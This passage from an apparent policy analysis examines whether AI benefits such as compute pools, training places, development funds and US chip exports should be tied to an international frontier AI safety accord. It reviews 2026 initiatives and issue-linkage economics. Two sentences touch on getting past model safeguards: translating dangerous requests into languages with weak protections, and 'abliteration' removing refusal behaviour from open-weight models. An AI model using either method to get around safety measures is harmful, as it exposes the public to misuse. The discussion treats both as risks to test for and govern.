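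The name refers to $1 billion a year for ten years, but UNDP speaks of "orchestrating" that sum, not giving it. It says the capital already exists among governments, development banks and private investors, and needs a shared focus. If the initiative reached its target, twenty countries would attract an average of $50 million a year each. Some of this would presumably be loans or shares that earn a return, so it would be worth less to a country than a grant of the same size.

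Reliance on investors also affects who benefits. Private money is hardest to find for the least prepared countries, as the Secretary-General's report points out, so investors may favour places where AI businesses already exist. UNDP's October announcement describes a move "from launch to delivery", but gives no figure for money invested or disbursed and mentions no safety condition. Its forecasts, including a contribution to 25 million jobs, are hopes for the next decade.

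The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes the sale of "full-stack" AI packages abroad. These packages combine chips and other hardware with data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies form a consortium and propose a package, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to designate it for government support. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026 but had not announced its decisions, according to the International Trade Administration (2026), which runs the programme.

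The programme's direct help goes to American exporters. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a designated package may receive diplomatic promotion, priority in the review of export licences and referrals for federal financing. This makes buying easier for a foreign government, perhaps with a loan, but the government still has to pay. The programme is therefore a marginal case of benefit-sharing, although it could give some countries access to technology that no training fund can provide.

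The programme's conditions concern politics and trade rather than catastrophic risk. According to the International Trade Administration, officials want to supply "trusted partners" and to build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". The programme also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A country could qualify as a trusted partner without accepting any safety duty.

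Even so, the United States could link these exports to an accord more easily than the UN could link a fund to one. It already decides which export licences to approve and how fast. If it processed applications faster for countries that had joined the accord, governments would soon notice. Neither the accord nor the export programme would have to mention the other.

### Which kinds of help countries can use

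The UN's scientific panel published a brief on capacity-building in November 2026. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already produced documented benefits. But besides access to AI, countries need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern the systems they use.

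Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, drew a similar lesson from the panel's first report in July. "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist," he said in a statement published by the UN.

By this standard, the proposed Global Fund is the best designed programme, but it has the least money. It would pay for skills, computing, data and models together, and help each country write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Donors can learn from a strategy which equipment and training a country expects to use, although a strategy alone does not improve a clinic or a farm.

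AI 10 Billion also fits the panel's findings fairly well. It begins with an analysis of each country, and its examples include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages and tools that help local clinic staff make decisions. These are the sort of narrow applications for which the panel found evidence.

American packages could bring far more computing power, but buyers need people who can judge whether a package suits local needs and keep it running. China's 5,000 places could help to train such people, though the number of places is a poor guide to how much participants will learn or whether they will find suitable jobs when they return.

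The Secretary-General's report says that over 87% of graduates from a German programme for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret because one official does not implement a national strategy alone, several graduates may come from the same government, and the report offers no comparison with countries that received no training.

The panel's most relevant finding for safety is that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some underrepresented languages. A country can measure the problem with test questions that native speakers help to write. The results would help its own citizens and everyone else, because an attacker anywhere can translate a dangerous request into a language with weak protections. A donor who paid for this testing would improve safety without attaching any condition, since the country would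 have its own reasons to do the work.

### Collecting benefits from rival providers

A country can accept AI benefits from the United States or China today without joining any safety accord, and neither provider asks in its published offer for a promise to join a future one.

Countries can also use more than one programme. Brazil, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have all signed the WAICO agreement. All four had also nominated institutions for a separate UN-linked AI capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. WAICO's founding agreement, as China Daily summarises it, contains no rule against buying American technology. The United States wants to reduce the use of Chinese systems, so it may be less tolerant of customers who also rely on them.

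This rivalry would make it harder to use benefits to persuade countries to join an accord. Suppose an American package is worth $100 million a year to a country, and the best Chinese alternative is worth $80 million. If the United States withdraws its package because the country refuses to join, the country loses only $20 million a year by switching to the Chinese one. If membership would cost it $30 million a year, it does better to refuse. A Chinese threat to withdraw benefits would be weak for the same reason, as long as the American package remained available.

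Each provider also has reasons unrelated to safety for supplying other countries. American officials want customers for American technology. TNW reports that China presents its cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, and quotes an Asian diplomat who says China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". A provider that insisted on safety duties might lose a partner to its rival.

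Some of the rival offers are harder to replace than others, however. Either country can run training courses and release open-weight models, so a poor country that wants training can get it from several sources. But a Gulf state that wants a very large data centre would have trouble replacing American chips, so the United States could ask more of it, within whatever security limits the accord placed on sharing the chips. This suits a narrow accord reasonably well, since binding duties matter more for countries that host large data centres than for those that want training.

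The United States and China could solve the problem by setting the same condition. If both were in the accord and both withheld certain benefits from countries outside it, no country could escape the condition by changing provider. But each would be tempted to gain influence by supplying countries the other had cut off. China would also find a joint condition awkward to defend, because it objects to making countries take sides.

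A less demanding approach is to leave existing programmes open to everyone and offer accord members an extra benefit. Rival offers would reduce the value of that benefit only if they matched it. Most of the programmes in the table below could serve as the open part of such an arrangement, but none yet provides the extra benefit.

| Instrument | Legal form | Members or beneficiaries | Money promised or sought | Money delivered | Who decides | Safety commitment required |
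|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 | Non-binding General Assembly resolutions | Developing countries | None | None under the resolutions themselves | Each donor | None; safety measures are recommendations |
| Global Digital Compact | Annex to a non-binding Assembly resolution | All UN members | None; it asked for financing options | None under the Compact itself | UN members and voluntary donors | None as a condition of help |
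| Global Fund for AI | Proposal for a voluntary fund | Mainly the least prepared countries | $3 billion target | None; still a proposal when last reported, in July 2026 | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients | None proposed; milestones would measure AI capacity |
| WAICO and China's offers | Intergovernmental agreement, plus separate Chinese pledges | 37 signatories by 31 July 2026; the training is for developing countries generally | 5,000 training places over five years; no published cash value | No published total | China, for its own offers | No specific duty in the published summary; safety is a general aim |
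| AI 10 Billion | Partnership between the African Development Bank and UNDP | Five African countries at first, twenty by the end of 2027 | Target of $1 billion a year for ten years, largely from other investors | No figure in UNDP's October 2026 announcement | The two organisations prepare projects; investors choose what to finance | None announced |
| American AI Exports Program | US executive order and Commerce Department programme | American exporters and buyers in partner countries | No fixed sum; possible referrals for federal loans and other financing | No designations announced as of 6 July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce designates packages; buyers decide whether to purchase | No accord or catastrophic-risk duty; buyers should be "trusted partners" |

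## How do current AI safety proposals treat benefits?

The programmes that offer AI benefits to other countries require no safety commitments in return, and the main safety proposals of late 2026 offer few benefits. Governments signed two statements on frontier AI that autumn and held a safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Each time they called for wider access to AI or for help in managing it, but they did not make either depend on whether a country joined. Some of the designs proposed by researchers do make benefits a right of membership.

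None of these proposals is a full two-track design. Bridgetown came closest.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission among the first signatories. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

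The leaders want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could run a narrow safety accord, but promising to explore it does not commit any state to an accord.

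In one of their two references to access, the leaders say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries that can benefit from AI and those that cannot. This limits how they should pursue safety. For example, if a testing rule made it too expensive for companies to release models in small markets, it would widen the gap, and the signatories would have reason to change it. But a country with little access today would gain nothing, because the leaders say only that the gap should not grow.

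The leaders also ask governments to ensure that every region has "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A country needs these things to find out whether a model is dangerous, so providing them would be close to implementation assistance. The request appears in the same numbered item as common standards and incident reports, which suggests that the leaders see help with evaluation as part of safety work rather than as a reward for it. They don't mention money or computing power, or say who should pay for the experts.

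Of the five designs, the Call for Control most resembles the one that has safety rules alongside unconnected programmes, though it isn't an accord. Its signatories want AI's benefits to spread but leave that work to others.

Several countries that a narrow accord would need have signed the statement anyway. They include the United Arab Emirates, the planned host of a five-gigawatt AI campus, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML. Kazakhstan, which has also joined China's new AI organisation, signed too, and Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories. These signatures are weak evidence that countries will support AI safety without being paid for it, because the statement obliges nobody to admit an inspector or limit a data centre. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not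 signed by 22 September.

### The Paris Call

Three of those absentees signed a more detailed declaration seven weeks later. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, the count had risen to 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

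The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks are close to the scope of a narrow safety accord. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all sides will share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no shared limits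 on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that it lacks enforcement power.

The signatories say in the opening sentence that AI should be "widely available to all", but they pledge no money, training or computing power towards this. They make firmer promises about sharing safety knowledge. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They also want an existing international network on AI measurement to help make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions.

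The repository would be useful, especially to a regulator starting from nothing, but it gives countries no reason to sign because it will be public. An official in Sierra Leone, which signed, could download the same files as an official in Liberia, which is not listed as a signatory. Open access is good for safety, since everyone gains when more countries can test models. Neither official could do much with the files, though, without trained staff and some computing power.

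The same shortage also affects the signatories' commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A country whose authority is understaffed, or that has none, would get less protection from this commitment than Britain or Japan. It could recognise another country's standards, but those might not cover the languages its people speak or the ways they use AI.

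Small states may care more about liability. Governments that signed the Paris Call recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants compensation for a hacked bank. The Paris Call falls short of that because it only recognises a need for clearer law, and one hacked bank might not count as large-scale damage. A binding version of its language on liability could still matter more to Barbados than a few training places, and would cost donors nothing unless a model caused harm.

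The passage on open-weight models could have larger economic effects. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which removes the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. A strict rule against releasing open-weight models could cost developers in poorer countries more than a modest fund would give back, but the signatories have not said which releases they would prohibit.

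### Macron's proposed penalty

The Paris Call mentions incentives once, as a way to encourage people who build AI to make it safe from the design phase onwards. It mentions none for countries deciding whether to sign. Macron suggested a stronger incentive in his video message to Bridgetown, where he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles. That condition is not in the declaration, so his co-signatories did not accept it by signing.

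His proposal would penalise countries or companies by restricting trade if they rejected the safety principles, whereas a two-track design would reward those that joined. Its effect would depend on who had to agree. If the condition applied to companies, Google and Meta would have to accept the principles or risk losing customers in any market that adopted the rule. A large market such as the European Union could put significant pressure on them. Barbados would face no such pressure because it has no frontier developer that sells models abroad.

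If the condition applied to countries, it would resemble the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, but without an international organisation to check each state's rules. Macron asked only for agreement to principles. A government could quickly agree to them and change nothing, so the threat might produce many signatures without improving safety much. To prevent this, the importing countries would have to decide what counted as compliance, and phrases such as "where appropriate" would give them little guidance.

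Like certification, the penalty would need no aid budget, but it would take something away from the countries it is meant to attract, which fits poorly with a declaration that AI should be available to all. Legally, the proposal is closest to formal conditionality, although the condition would be written into each market's trade rules rather than a fund's charter.

### What happened at Bridgetown

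Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. More than 250 participants from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to 谭 (2026) in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. Before the meeting, the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts to attend. They left military AI off the agenda and gave access, inclusion and linguistic diversity a separate roundtable. They planned no negotiated outcome, so the summit could produce requests and voluntary pledges but no new legal duties.

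Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, allAfrica reports. The last item on his list is "support so that every country can put them into practice".

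This would not be a narrow safety accord. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." He described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. It would probably also cover more than catastrophic risks, because Guterres wants countries to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. For example, testing whether a health chatbot gives bad advice in Barbadian creole is well worth doing but has little to do with loss of control.

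The support on Guterres's list is implementation assistance, which he puts inside the framework. Figures that Gill took from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* show the need for it. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which handle emergencies such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. A rule requiring every country to report and contain serious AI incidents would have little effect in a country without such a team.

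According to Xinhua, the summit made its appeal for investment in the Global South in a separate document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The regional pools that participants proposed would consist of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and several countries would share each pool's computing time. If 15 Caribbean states shared 1,000 GPUs equally, each would have the equivalent of about 67 running around the clock, which is enough to test and adapt existing models but far too few to train a frontier one.

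Published accounts of the proposal give no size, host or budget for the pool, and no rules on who could use the chips. Those details would determine whether the pool was implementation assistance or a development benefit. A pool that only regulators could use, for safety tests, would be implementation assistance. If local companies could use it for any purpose, it would be a development benefit, which most governments would find more attractive.

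The reports by Xinhua and the UN's news service don't tie the pools to the framework. Neither says that a country must join the framework talks to use a pool, or that developing countries will stay away from the talks until someone pays for the chips. The two requests seem to be connected only in that they came from the same summit and the same two hosts.

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Guterres made a similar point about unequal capacity to manage risks. This is a good reason to pay for both, but it is not issue linkage, because Mottley did not offer to accept safety duties if rich countries bought the chips, and no donor offered chips to countries that accepted such duties. If she is right that the capacity to understand and regulate AI makes a country safer, donors should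 want to pay for it even where they get no concession in return.

The requests also went to different people. Guterres addressed his to UN members, who would negotiate the framework, while the appeal for investment went to companies, banks and foundations as well as governments. A foundation that paid for a pool would have no vote in the framework talks, and a government that made a concession in those talks could not make the foundation pay. A bargain would need at least one party that could offer both funding and concessions, most likely a wealthy government that wanted the framework to succeed.

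Bridgetown therefore falls between separate instruments that are politically coordinated and programmes with no connection. A small change could move it towards political coordination. For instance, Norway could fund a Caribbean pool and consider which countries had taken part in the framework talks before renewing the grant. This would give countries a material reason to attend, but it would still not be a two-track design, because the framework is voluntary and broader than a safety accord.

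The Bridgetown package was loose enough that a government or company could support the part it liked without committing to the other, which probably helped to bring so many people together. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications ministry took away a message about good governance and sharing benefits more evenly, and that its minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control. According to allAfrica, Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, warned that AI was in some respects outpacing safety work, but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South.

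That may not last once negotiations begin. Guterres wants the framework finished within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026. He has promoted both the safety talks and his proposed Global Fund, which he has presented as a way to narrow the gap in capacity. His successor could easily pursue one and let the other lapse.

### What researchers have proposed

Researchers' proposals are more definite because researchers can design binding agreements without having to persuade anyone to sign them. An early example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed combining safety and benefits in a single institution, a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else's development and share the benefits of the consortium's work equitably among themselves.

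MAGIC is one of the designs that write benefits into the accord. Membership would be valuable because countries outside the consortium could not build their own advanced AI and would have no right to a share of the consortium's. But the consortium would have to decide what share was equitable while also running the world's most important research programme, so its mandate could hardly stay narrow. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether a ban on building advanced AI outside the consortium was politically feasible. Such a ban looks harder to achieve in December 2026 than it did in 2023, since several American and Chinese companies now have advanced models and large investments to protect.

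The framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research organisation, is an example of the second of the five designs. The parent treaty contains a general promise to share benefits, and the protocols contain the details. A country could accept duties on one subject without accepting them on another, as in a two-track design, but the shared parent treaty would keep the subjects legally connected.

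The order of the protocols affects countries' incentives. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with catastrophic risk, so a developing country would have to decide on its safety duties before it knew what a protocol on access to AI would give it. It could trust the general promise in the parent treaty, or wait to sign until the access protocol was ready. If many countries waited, starting with safety would save little time. If access came first, frontier states would worry about sharing valuable technology and then failing to get safety duties in return. Negotiating both protocols at once would ease these fears, but the negotiation would be bigger and slower.

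Scholefield and colleagues recommend a much narrower agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with its compute threshold, audits and power to pause development. The condition in the treaty's name concerns risk, because a pause would follow only if auditors found the danger unacceptable. The treaty does not make any benefit depend on joining. A state would join mainly to get other states' developers to accept the same limits. That could appeal strongly to the United States and China, each of which worries about what the other is building, but it would appeal less to a country with no frontier developers.

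The treaty could nevertheless serve as the safety track of a two-track design, because its main duties all concern dangerous models and it leaves development aid to others. The other track might be a GPU pool of the kind participants proposed at Bridgetown, with its own budget and board. A donor would still have to fund the pool and decide how much refusing to join the treaty should count against a country. If the donor ignored refusals, the pool would be an ordinary aid programme, while excluding every country outside the treaty would give the donor more influence but deny computing power to regulators who might have used it to find dangerous flaws in a model.

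## When does a benefit outside the accord change the decision to join?

A government deciding whether to join an accord compares what it can expect inside with what it can expect outside, so how a donor treats countries that stay out can matter more than the size of the benefit. Economists' work on linkage helps to show when the difference between joining and staying out is large enough to change the government's decision.

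### How a second issue creates a bargain

Suppose a frontier state wants inspectors to enter another country's data centres. The inspections would make the frontier state better off by 6 and the host worse off by 2. The host wants cloud computing credits, which would make it better off by 5 and the frontier state worse off by 3. If the two governments discuss each issue separately, the host refuses the inspections and the frontier state refuses the credits. If they settle both together, each has a net gain of 3.

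Tollison and Willett (1979) gave an early account of such bargains in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. Vaaßen (2022), in the master's dissertation *The scope of international agreements*, summarises their argument that linkage can help countries share the gains from an agreement when they don't compensate each other directly. The frontier state could pay the host in cash, but Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* that governments rarely do this. A legislature may find it easier to approve computing credits from domestic companies than a cash payment to a foreign government.

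Tollison and Willett were also wary of linkage. They thought most well-known proposals for it came from countries trying to extend their bargaining power or veto on one issue to others. A developing country could easily see an American offer of chips as such an attempt.

They also warned, as Vaaßen reports, that linkage becomes harder to negotiate when there are many parties, or many interests within each party. Two governments have only one bargain to strike, but twenty form 190 pairs, and each pair might want a different exchange of credits, training and inspections. Adding issues also multiplies the possibilities. Vaaßen cites an example by the economists Horn and Mavroidis in which two agreements each have four possible combinations of strategies. Negotiators must consider eight combinations if the agreements are separate and 16 if they are merged. With a third agreement of the same size,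 the figures would be 12 and 64. Conconi thinks this difficulty helps explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in global ones.

Keeping benefit-sharing programmes separate from the accord avoids some negotiation because members don't have to agree on what each of them will receive. Donors can make their own offers to the few countries whose participation matters most.

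### Three kinds of linkage

Conconi uses the economist Giovanni Maggi's classification of linkage. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over several issues at once, such as by exchanging inspections for credits. In enforcement linkage, they punish a breach on one issue by acting on another, as when a donor suspends credits because a host has turned inspectors away. Participation linkage uses incentives on one issue to bring countries into an agreement on another.

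A two-track design relies mainly on participation linkage. The European Union (EU) uses a version of this in trade, offering extra tariff preferences to vulnerable developing countries that have ratified certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. The EU grants these preferences on its own authority, so the benefit is outside the conventions, but written rules determine who qualifies.

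The case for enforcement linkage is less clear. Conconi describes a result from Bernheim and Whinston's study of firms that compete in several markets. Applied to governments, it implies that linkage adds nothing if the countries are alike and the issues are alike and independent. A country that expects punishment on both issues will cheat on both at once, so the temptation grows as much as the penalty. Countries differ greatly in AI, so linkage could help, but economists disagree about when. When the issues are complements, linkage makes cooperation harder according to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, but it can increase cooperation on both issues in Nuno Limão's model of trade and pollution, which Conconi also reviews.

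In Limão's model, linking two independent issues improves cooperation on one at the expense of the other. By analogy, a donor who used a training fund to enforce inspections might get better inspections but a less reliable fund.

### When states must cooperate on both issues or neither

Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish linkage, which lets states combine issues, from a tie-in rule, which requires every agreement to cover all of them. Under a tie-in between safety and benefits, no group of states could share compute without also accepting safety duties.

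In Conconi and Perroni's model, three identical countries trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. The countries first form binding agreements and then set their tariffs and pollution taxes. Without a tie-in, they can choose among ten kinds of arrangement. For example, all three might cooperate on trade while only two cooperate on pollution. A tie-in leaves three possibilities: all three cooperate on both issues, none cooperates on either, or two cooperate on both without the third. Conconi and Perroni examine when full cooperation is stable, meaning that no country or group can gain by proposing an alternative that would itself survive the others' response.

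A tie-in can make full cooperation stable by ruling out some alternatives to it. Suppose countries A, B and C are considering a safety accord and a compute pool. C proposes that all three share the pool but only A and B accept the safety duties. If A and B have no better response, C gets the compute without the duties, unless a tie-in forbids the proposal.

But a tie-in can also help a country that wants to stay out of both agreements. Suppose C leaves both and expects A and B to go ahead without it. Without a tie-in, A and B might respond by cooperating on only one issue, because that suits them better once C has gone. If this would leave C worse off than full cooperation, C has a reason to stay. A tie-in prevents that response, which removes that reason to stay.

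In the trade and pollution model, a tie-in is more likely to help when the pollution stakes are small compared with trade and outsiders can easily benefit from other countries' pollution cuts. It is more likely to do harm when compliance is expensive and outsiders gain little from a partial agreement. This tentatively suggests that a tie-in would work better on a country that wants compute and has few data centres to inspect than on one that hosts many. However, the countries in the model are identical, while an accord's members would be very unequal.

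Conconi and Perroni conclude that countries need to be able to trade concessions across issues, but that requiring them to do so may not help. This favours a two-track design over a strict tie-in, because donors and recipients could still trade concessions without having to do so in every agreement.

Separate agreements also make it easier to leave one without leaving the other. In a model by Van Long and colleagues (2022), countries sign before they know how well each part of an agreement will turn out, and cannot later leave only one part. They prefer a joint agreement only if three conditions hold. Vaaßen extends the model to include shocks that affect every country at once, such as a wave of protectionism, and finds that these make a joint agreement even less attractive.

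For example, suppose a frontier state gains 4 a year from the accord, but turns out to lose 6 a year from the compute pool because chips leak to a rival. If one treaty covers both, the state loses 2 a year and leaves. If the treaties are separate, it can quit the pool and remain in the accord. Recipients may still prefer a single treaty, because if the state lost only 3 a year from the pool, it would have a reason to keep contributing. Under separate treaties, it could stop contributing and keep the safety gain.

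### The participation condition

A short calculation shows when a benefit is enough to make a country join. Let *g* be the benefit's value to the country, *p1* its chance of receiving the benefit if it joins the accord, and *p0* its chance if it stays out. Let *c* be the burden of joining, which includes admitting inspectors, passing new laws and limiting what its own firms may build. Joining also makes the country safer by *b*, perhaps because a reckless developer can no longer operate there. Other countries' restraint makes it safer by a further *s*, whether or not it joins.

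Inside the accord, the country can expect *p1* × *g* + *b* + *s* − *c*. Outside, it can expect *p0* × *g* + *s*. It joins if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Since *s* appears in both, it cancels out, which leaves the participation condition:

**(p1 − p0) × g ≥ c − b**

The left side is the extra benefit the country expects from joining, and the right side is the net cost of membership. The term *s* drops out, which reflects the free-rider problem, since other countries' restraint gives this country no reason to join.

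Suppose *c* is 6, *b* is 2 and *g* is 10, in arbitrary units. Membership then has a net cost of 4, so the gap between the two chances must be at least 0.4. The table compares four arrangements using invented chances.

| Arrangement | Chance inside (p1) | Chance outside (p0) | Extra benefit from joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tie | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7 | Joins, and is 3 better off than outside |
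| Universal fund | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | Stays out, because joining would leave it 4 worse off |
| Weak political linkage | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | Stays out, because joining would leave it 1 worse off |
| Strong political linkage | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5 | Joins, and is 1 better off than outside |

The last three arrangements give a member the same 0.7 chance of receiving the benefit and differ only in how donors treat countries outside the accord. Political linkage therefore depends on donors being willing to refuse outsiders, which is hard for a donor that also wants to reduce poverty or keep a country away from a rival. If a rival offers a substitute, only the benefit's extra value over the substitute counts towards *g*.

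A larger benefit can make up for a small gap. Under weak political linkage, the benefit would have to be worth about 13.3 instead of 10 to bring the country in. No universal fund is large enough to do this, because its gap is zero. Reducing the cost of joining may be cheaper than increasing the benefit. If implementation assistance lowered *c* from 6 to 5, the country would need a gap of only 0.3, and weak political linkage would be just enough.

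Donors can also widen the gap by treating outsiders worse. Conconi describes another model by Limão, in which a large country cuts tariffs for a small one in return for concessions on matters such as labour standards. The large country then has a reason to raise tariffs on everyone else, because this makes the small country's lower tariffs more valuable. Similarly, a state that supplied chips to accord members could tighten its export rules for non-members. This would cost little aid money, but it would hurt the countries that benefit-sharing is meant to help.

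The country in the example would do best under the universal fund. Leaving aside *s*, it could expect 7 while staying out, compared with 4 as a member under the legal tie. Developing countries therefore have a good reason to ask for benefits without conditions, even if they do not object to the accord.

A legal tie won't always give members as high as a 0.8 chance of receiving the compute. Horn and colleagues, cited by Conconi, compared 14 EU trade agreements with 14 American ones. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many commitments outside the World Trade Organization's remit, but many of their obligations were not legally enforceable. If a vague promise of compute gave members only a 0.5 chance of receiving it, and outsiders still had a 0.1 chance, the gap would be 0.4 and the country would be indifferent between joining and staying out.

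The same condition applies when a member later decides whether to stay, except that only future benefits count. If a donor delivers every benefit on the day of signing, the left side of the condition falls to zero while the member's duties continue.

These chances are the government's own estimates, so a donor's intentions matter only if others believe them. A donor who firmly intends to exclude outsiders but is widely expected to give in has weak linkage.

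### What the frontier state can accept

A frontier state cares less about the fund than about the risk that the accord's mandate will widen. Suppose it gains 4 from a narrow accord, after paying its share of the benefits, but would lose 20 if the mandate later widened to cover, say, the price of its models. If the chance of widening is *q*, its expected gain from joining is 4 − 20*q*, so it joins only if *q* is at most 0.2.

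A design has to satisfy both this limit and the participation condition. Suppose the legal tie persuaded the developing country but created a 0.3 chance that the mandate would widen. The frontier state would then expect to lose 2 and would stay out, probably withholding its contribution to the benefits. If strong political linkage held the chance at 0.1, the frontier state would expect to gain 2, and both would join. This example supports a two-track design, but it assumes that separate instruments make a wider mandate less likely.

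Larger benefits can also reduce the risk the frontier state will accept. If it had to contribute another 2 to the fund, its gain from a narrow accord would fall from 4 to 2, and it would accept at most a 0.1 chance of a wider mandate. An easy right to withdraw would have the opposite effect. If the state could limit its loss to 8 by leaving quickly, it could accept a chance of up to 0.5, but the other members would have less reason to rely on its promises.

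### What benefits without conditions can do

A universal fund can encourage governments to join if it changes how they see the accord, even though it treats members and outsiders alike and so adds no direct incentive in the participation condition. A prime minister can defend the accord in parliament more easily if the frontier states have already helped to train the country's engineers. The accord then looks less like an attempt by rich countries to protect their lead, which lowers the political part of *c*. Wider use of AI might also increase *b*, because a country that runs its hospitals with AI has more to fear from unsafe systems.

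Suppose goodwill lowers *c* from 6 to 5 and greater use of AI raises *b* from 2 to 3. The net cost of joining falls from 4 to 2. The country still stays out if it receives nothing extra for joining, but a smaller members-only benefit would now be enough for it to join. With a gap of 0.5, the extra benefit has to be worth 4 instead of 8.

Universal benefits could also make joining harder. A country that uses free compute to build an AI industry will have companies that may object to inspections. People may also be grateful to the donor without becoming more supportive of an accord, especially if the donor's rival offers similar help and has not signed.

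Unconditional help makes most sense where the accord requires very little of a country. If it requires only a law against using AI to build biological weapons, the country may gain at least as much from the accord as joining costs it, and so have reason to join without any payment. Joining costs much more for a country with large data centres, and the goodwill created by unconditional help is unlikely to be enough to persuade it.

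These effects of goodwill are plausible but hard to measure, and the main studies of linkage do not test them. Researchers have mostly examined benefits in the same treaty as the duties, or games in which the rules impose the penalty.

### Evidence from military alliances

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, tested whether offers of trade cooperation helped European states agree on military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Alliance databases usually list only the treaties that states concluded, so Poast used diplomatic histories to find talks that failed. He matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, and found that an offer made agreement more likely. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

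This large effect comes from very few offers. The full dataset in *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013) covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. Only 20 included an economic offer, and 12 of those offers concerned trade. Historians may also have left out offers made in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data fell to 23 percentage points.

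He also found no benefit from trade offers between 1815 and 1859. The offers appeared to lower the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the sample was so small that he urged great caution. His explanation is that European governments did not yet value free trade much, and many suspected that Britain promoted it for its own advantage. The same problem could arise with AI, since a government that fears dependence on American chips or Chinese models may not see an offer of them as a reward.

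Poast also examined whether trade provisions made alliances more reliable for buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are therefore risky allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often. Poast argues that if linkage works for such vulnerable states, it should work almost anywhere. But allies may have offered trade mainly to the buffer states they already intended to defend.

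The trade provisions Poast studied were part of the alliance treaties, so his evidence is closer to legal linkage than to political linkage. Putting two promises in one treaty doesn't always make one legally depend on the other, but it connects them much more firmly than leaving a separate fund to a donor's discretion. The talks also involved only a few states, so the evidence is more useful for a bargain between the United States and one data-centre host than for an accord with a hundred members.

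### Evidence from environmental treaties

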